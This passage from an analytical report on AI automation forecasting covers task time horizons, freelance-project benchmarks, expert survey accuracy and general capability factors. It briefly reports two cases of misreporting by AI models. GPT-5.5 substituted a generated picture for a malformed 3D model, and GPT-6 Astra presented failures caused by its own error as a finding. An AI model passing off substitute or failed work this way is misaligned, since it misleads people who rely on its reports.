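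On METR's slope, the same gain would have raised the task length from 1.5 hours to less than four, doubling it about every 11 months. If the curve were perfectly flat, any improvement would extend the length without limit. Mertens and colleagues point out this problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which is still rapid but gives a very different impression from a doubling time of 2.7 months.

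The length of task that systems can manage depends just as much on the required success rate. At 80%, the study's curves never put that length above about five minutes during the period it covered. The study projects that success will reach 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030 if recent progress continues, and it calls this an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast. At 88%, about one answer in eight would still need a person's help, and someone would first have to identify it.

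### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects instead of short answers. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, and the data company Scale AI created it from paid work that freelancers had already done. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The index excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

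An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps using software tools, receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the paid professional's work. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on these projects stays flat or rises slightly as the time a person would need increases. Current models can do some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art. But they still cannot transcribe music or test a game by playing it in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly.

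This result is strong evidence against a steep slope, but it doesn't show whether the slope is shallow or flat. Suppose the longer half of the projects take about ten times as long as the shorter half, and an agent completes 24 of the 120 shorter ones. If METR's slope held, the agent should complete about nine of the 120 longer ones, and a gap that large would be hard to miss. If the slope found by Mertens and colleagues held, it should complete about 19, and luck could easily hide a difference of five. When the Center for AI Safety published the finding, its best agent was completing fewer than one project in six, and the pattern may change as agents improve.

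### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index was launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* adds that the projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2% of the value, so they were cheaper than average. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. (Early reports gave 16.1%, because, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, evaluators had scored only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.)

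Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest reported leaderboard, dated 10 November 2026, with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The article calls the projects a "weighted selection", but each project seems to count equally towards the score, since all five percentages listed match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (41.3%, for example, is 99 projects).

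The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. At launch, agents worked with a standard set of tools and a budget of $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was running models in their developers' own coding tools, with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent that checks the work against a demanding client's standards and sends it back for revision until it passes or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this review improves results, which is consistent with undetected mistakes being a large part of the problem.

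Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each change contributed. Rerunning one of the 2025 models with the 2026 tools and budget would give a useful comparison. Without that comparison, the scores measure the best complete system available at each date, which is what a customer would care about.

A system that can complete a project may not do so cheaply. If Fable 5 had spent all of the larger $150 budget on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. Its actual cost was lower because most runs ended before reaching the limit. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same maximum spending would come to about $360 per accepted project, not counting the cost of identifying the failures.

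Identifying which tasks current systems can complete without help is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On GPT-5.5, the judge then reported a success rate of 17.9%, whereas human evaluators had found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

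### What succeeds and what fails

In 2025, agents did best at making sound effects, separating voices from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and collecting data. Most of these projects start with a simple request and end in a single product. Agents were much worse at following detailed instructions to edit existing material. One agent was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring, but it ignored the picture and delivered images of two new rings that did not match each other.

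Scale AI examined the failures at launch and found work below a professional standard in 45.6% of them, incomplete or malformed deliverables in 35.7%, unusable or corrupt files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. The categories overlap because one project can fail in several ways. An agent can find corrupt files and missing parts by opening its own work, so better tools and a second agent should help with them. Poor taste is harder to fix this way because the second agent may share it.

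Fable 5's later attempt at a ring was much better, but the prongs holding the stone were still crudely shaped. The Center for AI Safety chose three Fable 5 projects as illustrations, including this ring, and considered none of them good enough to deliver. Welingelichte Kringen reports that, as of November, the hardest projects were still those with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Programming also often went wrong, despite the long horizons models reach on METR's software tasks.

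The house is more like the chain of steps than a logo is, because a misplaced wall spoils every later view. But the difficulty comes from how many parts depend on one another, and a project can have many interdependent parts without taking a person long. That may be why human time predicts success so poorly on freelance work.

### Waves or tides?

METR's software tasks come closest to crashing waves, because success falls steeply enough with task length that longer tasks come within reach one range of lengths at a time. The written answers to workplace tasks studied by Mertens and colleagues look like a rising tide. The freelance projects fit neither pattern well. Progress on them has not moved from short projects to long ones, but the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, much faster than performance on the workplace tasks improved.

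Much of that rise came recently. On the November leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had completed 43 projects and its successor 99. Mertens and colleagues argue that workers are less likely to be caught by surprise when AI improves gradually across many tasks. That may be true of short written answers, but it offers little reassurance to a freelance animator, because success can jump quickly across a kind of work even when project length doesn't affect which projects AI completes first.

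### Work that is two-thirds right

Partial scores can make a system look closer to automating a task than it is. Epoch AI, which developed the FrontierMath test, tried models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

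These results are compatible because one missed requirement, such as a wrong clause in a contract, can make the whole piece of work unacceptable. A model's average score can therefore rise a long way before it completes any task, and it may then start completing several within a short time.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read, whereas an Epoch designer produced a simple chart.

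In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, the units of text that models process, to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra missed this mistake and presented the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Another check would have helped only if the checker had asked why the answers were missing.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, its score will understate how much of the job machines have taken over.

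Newer models still do not meet Epoch's standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and all of them fell short. Yet Fable 5.2 reportedly completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The two results show that performance depends heavily on the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects require a self-contained product, while Epoch's tasks also require a model to find the relevant context and decide what is worth doing.

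Agents' Last Exam tests AI systems on professional assignments that take several steps. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from 17 November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The test gives partial credit, so these differences do not show how many assignments any of the models completed.

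The comparison with Fable 5.2 is also uneven. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Astra scored 50 points higher on them than on the rest, those nine tasks would account for 3.7 points of its 5.5-point lead.

Another result from the same announcement is better evidence of how well the system works without help. AA-AnalystAgent tests systems with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, and got each of the others wrong at least once. A customer who cannot tell which questions it answers reliably still has to check every answer.

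## How well have forecasts of the order of automation held up?

Forecasters have been predicting for more than a decade which tasks machines would take over first, and we can now check some of their predictions. The order and the dates need separate checks, because a forecaster who puts every date ten years too late may still have the order right, and dates that are right on average don't guarantee the right order. The third step of the forecasting argument depends only on the order.

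### Seven forecasts from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 352 of whom replied. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to reach 32 milestones and, separately, take over certain occupations. Each saw only some of the questions, so as few as 24 people judged a given milestone. The forecast date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%.

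| Task | Standard | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | As good and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Demonstrations only |
| Translation | About as good as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | Probably met |
| School history essay | High marks, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met in 2023 |
| Truck driving | Better and cheaper than human drivers | 2027 | Early commercial runs |
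| Novel or short story | Makes the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Unmet in 2023, unclear since |
| Putnam mathematics competition | As good as the best human entrants | 2050 | Met by 2025 |
| Surgery | Better and cheaper than human surgeons | 2053 | Experiments only |

The outcome for essays comes from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the milestones in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Levermore (2023) had graded them in February and did not yet count the essay milestone as met, but the two agree on the other 31. Alexander calls the essay forecast exactly right because he uses only one version of the question, for which the answers gave 2023. Grace and colleagues averaged two versions and got 2026.

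Both graders also counted translation as unmet. Language models have since improved so much that they very probably meet this low standard in the major languages.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. This is the company's own figure, and the exam had been public for almost a year. But the research-level results described earlier make it hard to doubt that machines have passed this milestone, about 25 years ahead of the forecast.

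Progress on the physical tasks has been slower. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry in 2024, but did not establish that it could work as fast as a shop employee. The self-driving truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The same year, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs.

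The experts expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before they matched the best Putnam entrants, but machines matched the Putnam entrants first. If we count essays, translation and the Putnam competition as met and the other four tasks as unmet, there are 12 pairs of one met and one unmet task. The forecast put the met task first in seven of them.

### Did the experts know the order?

Seven tasks are too few to settle this, but the full list similarly suggests that the experts predicted the overall pace well. Levermore judged that machines had reached ten milestones by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). They would have scored about 0.27 if the experts had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long.

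To test the order, Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones. The score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about which tasks would come first. However, he reports only one shuffle, and another might have scored differently.

A more direct check is to pair each milestone that he judged met in his table with each that he judged unmet. The experts had given the met milestone the earlier date in 61% of these pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. This small advantage came mostly from four milestones that they put at least 20 years away: deciphering a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, matching the best Putnam entrants and proving publishable theorems. Without these four, the figure falls to 52%.

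The experts could therefore identify a few tasks as distant but could barely rank the rest. The two mathematical tasks have since turned out to be much less distant than they thought. They expected machines to prove publishable theorems routinely by about 2059. The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts has not strictly met that milestone, which also requires the machine to choose the theorems, because OpenAI supplied the problems.

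The task that the experts expected machines to achieve first was beating the best human players at Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult. They predicted this would take three years, but machines had still not done it in 2023. Perhaps no major laboratory tried very hard. The survey asked what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, but graders can only check what laboratories have done.

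### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answer was 45 years (2061). They asked others when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answer was 122 years (2138).

The date for automating all occupations should not be later than the date for all tasks, because occupations consist of tasks. Even if an occupation includes duties nobody would list as a task, that hardly justifies a difference of 77 years. The answers about AI researchers make even less sense, because North American respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years but to take over the work of AI researchers only in 124 years.

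Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. He also notes that the question about all occupations came at the end of a list of specific occupations. Perhaps people who had just pictured a surgeon found it easier to think of obstacles to automation.

Wording affected the milestones too. Respondents said machines would have an even chance of being able to write a top-40 song in ten years, but when asked how likely this was within ten years, they said 27.5%. Differences in wording can therefore distort the order as well as the dates. In the table above, for example, truck driving and surgery come from the questions about occupations, and the other five tasks come from the list of milestones.

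AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times. It conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian press report, gives results from that round.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
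| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but AI Impacts still cannot fully explain it. The latest survey also had a response rate of only 10%, and it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne forecast the order of automation and gave their reasons. The paper is best known for its estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and other researchers first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating those judgements to nine O*NET measures, such as manual dexterity,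 originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The model could extend the original judgements to more occupations, but it could not test whether they were right.

The nine measures stood for three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne expected most transport, office and factory work to be automated first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and work that needed creative or social intelligence would be automated last. They gave housekeeping cleaners a 69% probability of automation and writers about 4%.

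Manipulation has held up best as a bottleneck to automation. Perception has held up less well, since machines soon matched people at labelling photographs, though finding a sock under a hotel bed is harder for them. Creative intelligence has held up worst, given the freelance logos and new mathematical proofs described earlier, although machines still often fail at creative work that needs taste.

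The evidence on social intelligence is mixed. The donation experiment showed that machines can now be more persuasive than professionals, but it did not test whether they could comfort a frightened patient or keep a client's trust for ten years. Frey and Osborne were right that social work contains difficult tasks, but persuasion, one of their nine measures, was a poor example.

### Later forecasts

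The 2022 survey repeated the milestone questions with a mostly new group. Alexander found that nine milestones arrived earlier than this group expected, and eight of those arrived before the date by which the group gave them a 10% chance. Machines had reached some of the nine before the survey. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

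Alexander puts the correlation between the order the group expected and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. One reason may be that the group barely ranked the milestones. It forecast the same date, 2027, five years after the survey, for 16 of the 32 milestones, including folding laundry and matching the best Putnam entrants.

The Putnam forecast nevertheless looks much better now than it did when Alexander was writing. The new group had made it 24 years earlier, and machines reached the milestone only slightly before the new date. On the version of the question that Alexander uses, the group also moved the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Its forecasts for the next few months were very inaccurate, but it had moved the 2016 forecasts with the largest errors in the right direction.

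In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave machines at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028. These included building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model, and producing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's. The first two are programming tasks, and METR's recent time horizons suggest that machines can probably do them already.

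The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts about AI every month. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and the general public. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

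The panel again underestimated the pace of progress in the spring of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon that Naam puts at four hours. If that is right, a model had exceeded both year-end forecasts within three weeks of the survey opening.

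Surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, but the researchers surveyed still underestimated AI's progress in programming.

Some recent forecasts of AI progress were close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They were fairly close on two other benchmarks, one for computer use and one for fixing software. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

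### Human difficulty or unforeseen methods?

One explanation for the errors is that forecasters assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. That assumption would make the 2016 dates look natural, since almost anyone can fold a shirt but very few people can win the Putnam competition. Moravec's paradox, described decades earlier, contradicts it. The assumption may still have influenced the Cybench forecasts, since Epoch AI found that some respondents had cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend.

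This explanation does not fit the games. Very few people can win the World Series of Poker, yet the 2016 experts correctly predicted that machines would play well enough to win it in less than four years. They also expected machines to be able to beat the best players of StarCraft, a fast and complicated strategy game, within six years.

Another explanation is that forecasters could not foresee which training methods would work. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the 2016 survey, so an expert could reasonably expect reinforcement learning to master other games soon. Few could have known how much machines would learn from predicting text. This explanation fits Levermore's finding that progress was faster than forecast in writing and programming but slower in games and robotics.

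The 2022 survey suggests that unforeseen methods probably explain more of the 2016 errors than human difficulty does. The Putnam competition was no easier for people in 2022 than in 2016, but language models had improved enormously. Forecasts shortened most for proving theorems, the Putnam competition and writing a bestseller, all of which rely on writing or reasoning. Respondents seem to have changed their minds because they had seen a method that might work. When they saw no promising method, they may have judged a task by how hard it is for people.

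Neither explanation shows why half the milestones had the same date in the 2022 survey. Alexander suggests that forecasters often name a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, whatever the current year is. Over the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if forecasters had always named the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

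### How much to trust a forecast of order made today

Forecasts a year ahead can be fairly accurate when a method already works and forecasters extend its trend. Forecasts of which tasks will be automated first over the next 20 years have a much worse record, especially when they predict that a cognitive task will be automated late because few people can do it.

Ease of checking looks like a better guide to the order of automation, but Wei and Karpathy proposed it in 2025, when they already knew which tasks machines had learned. In 2016 it would have led to some of the same mistakes. Angry Birds gives an instant score and can be replayed without limit, while a history essay can't be scored as exactly. Yet machines learned to write the essay first, by imitating human text.

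Forecasters should therefore name the method they expect to work when they predict the order of automation. The prediction that physical tasks will lag has held up well since 2013, but it also depends on which methods work. If someone finds a way of training robots that works as well as pre-training did for text, cleaning hotel rooms could move up the order as quickly as writing school essays did.

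## Do AI capabilities rise together across domains?

The fourth step of the forecasting argument is that gains in the domains where machines advance early spread to other domains. Test scores provide the most evidence on this, and a new model usually beats its predecessor on most benchmarks at once. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on a different kind of test almost as well as on a similar one.

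Such correlations show that capabilities have risen together, but they do not show why.

### One number for ability

The simplest way to describe the pattern is to give every model a single ability and every test item a single difficulty. The chance that model *i* solves item *j* is then a logistic function of the difference between them:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

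where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability and *b*<sub>j</sub> the item's difficulty. The formula has the same form as the one for chess ratings, with the item in the place of the opponent. Here it is for two models and two items:

| | Easy item (difficulty 0) | Hard item (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (ability 3) | 95% | 73% |

Model A does as well on the easy item as model B does on the hard one, because ability exceeds difficulty by 1 in both cases. On either item, B's odds of success are about 7.4 times A's. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the percentages, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

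Real models fit this description only approximately, since one model can be better than another at proofs and worse at contracts, but the fit is close enough for a single index to be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce the published scores, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them, so it can track progress for longer than any single benchmark can.

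Each benchmark also has its own slope. Epoch AI notes that when the slope is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark will probably saturate quickly.

Equal steps on the index do not necessarily represent equal increases in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of each interval depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

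### How much a general factor explains

Researchers often measure how far scores move together with principal component analysis. They rescale every test to the same average and spread, and then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If this first component accounts for most of the variance, the tests have a strong general factor. When *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, its share is

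(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If every pair of 12 tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 54% of the variance in scores. If every pair correlates at 0.8, it accounts for 82%. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and the general factor of human intelligence accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

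Ilić and Gignac found a stronger general factor in language models, but left open whether it reflects something like intelligence or only acquired expertise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming.

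One factor also dominates in more recent analyses, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
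| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

(Zhu's 96 include some models more than once, at different settings.) These shares are not strictly comparable, because the formula gives a higher share with fewer tests. At a correlation of 0.5, five tests give 60% rather than 54%.

The number of smaller factors is much less certain. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that up to three factors exceed chance. Zhu notes that earlier studies extracted three factors from 29 models and eight from 60, and that the counts differ partly because the studies used different rules for deciding which factors count. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains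 only about half of the variance. Epoch AI used more varied tests, including video and computer games, and had to estimate many missing scores.

### Is the general factor just the calendar?

Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will correlate strongly in a sample of models released over several years, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

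Krakauer and Zhu both checked this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. In Krakauer's data, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, a related measure, the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to confirm a real fall. Zhu also reports that in Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

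So a general factor remains even among models of the same age. Differences in spending could still explain it, because a developer with more computing power, data and staff than its rivals can release a model that is better at everything than the models they release at the same time.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, but the later group contains only four models. He also points out that once he removes the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. The general factor in his data is close to a plain average of the five tests, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, so most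 of the negative correlation would appear even if there were no trade-off between skills.

Zhu also examined four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. For each one, Zhu predicted the models' scores from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and a three-factor version accounted for 81%. Release date and scale alone accounted for 46%. The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, so the task was easier than predicting work performance from exams alone. Predicting which model will do better at paid work is also easier than predicting whether any model will do it acceptably.

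### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI.

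Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If improving at agentic coding raised every other ability equally, the Claude models should have been just as exceptional at mathematics. Results from autumn 2026 fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, while Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Astra. But the two comparisons use different Claude models, and a component this small is weak evidence of a limit to how far gains in one skill spread to others.

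### Predicting mathematics from code

Domains can be linked by how models solve problems as well as by scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) looks at how models solve problems that they all get right. The researchers collected transcripts of correct solutions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A language model read pairs of transcripts for the same problem and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers then used earlier models of known ability to convert these judgements into predictions of how newer models would do on harder problems.

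Judgements of coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as judgements of transcripts from those subjects did. Mean squared errors were between 0.08 and 0.31 for the coding and cybersecurity transcripts, compared with 0.42 for mathematics transcripts predicting mathematical ability and 0.21 for science transcripts predicting scientific ability.

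Prediction in the other direction was much weaker. Coding transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 0.14, but the error was 1.59 with science transcripts and 2.52 with mathematics transcripts. Neither was significantly better than assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one, which gave an error of 2.14.

The study describes this as transfer across domains, but only the judge's predictions carried over. Nobody trained a model on coding to see whether its mathematics improved, so the result does not show that improving one skill improves the other. The asymmetry also does not show that coding skill spreads to mathematics more easily than the reverse. Coding transcripts may give a judge more evidence. On the study's scales, the newer models also differed more from the older ones in coding than in the other subjects, which left more room for error.

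### Jagged profiles

A model can be much better at some tasks than at others that people find about equally hard. Karpathy calls this "jagged intelligence", and researchers often call it jaggedness. Correlations between test scores cannot reveal it, because they are unaffected by the average score on each test. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 at remembering last week's instructions. The scores correlate perfectly, even though all three models are very poor at the second task.

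*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult in ten domains drawn from a leading theory of human mental abilities. Each domain is worth up to ten percentage points of the total score.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
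| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Scores rose in seven domains between the two models and stayed the same in three. Both models scored zero on memory storage, which means that neither could keep learning from experience. A human translator who learns that a client prefers "supplier" to "vendor" still remembers it a month later.

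The totals depend on weighting all domains equally. The profile also cannot show progress beyond the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so the profile understates how uneven a model is if its mathematics is superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues say their measure does not directly predict automation. The scores also predate the models of 2026.

### Time horizons in different domains

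METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares 50% time horizons across domains, using nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. For questions about videos, a time horizon would have had little meaning because the length of the video hardly affected success.

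These levels are out of date because software horizons have since grown to many hours, but the difference between a gap in level and a gap in growth rate matters more. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than the leaders' but doubles every four months will reach their present level in just under two years. A domain that grows more slowly than the leaders keeps falling further behind. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months only doubles.

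METR calls its individual estimates noisy. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and for those METR had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. The choice of domains may also make growth look too uniform, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to score, and such tasks are also easy to train on. METR notes that the main skills of managers and nurses hardly appear in these tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

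### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI calls two possible explanations for similar growth in separate domains the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability needs its own training, and developers train for all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

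The invented scores below show why it is hard to tell these worlds apart using benchmarks. Each developer spends more on training than the last. In the deep world, the extra spending improves one ability that every task uses. In the contingent world, the developer pays separately to improve at mathematics, coding and contracts, and progress in one does not carry over to the others.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Contracts | Untrained task, deep world | Untrained task, contingent world |
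|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Third | 70 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The scores for mathematics, coding and contracts are the same in both worlds. In each world, every pair of these tests correlates perfectly, and a general factor explains all of the variance. The only way to tell the two worlds apart is to test a task that nobody trained for, so a hundred more benchmarks would not help if developers had trained for all of them.

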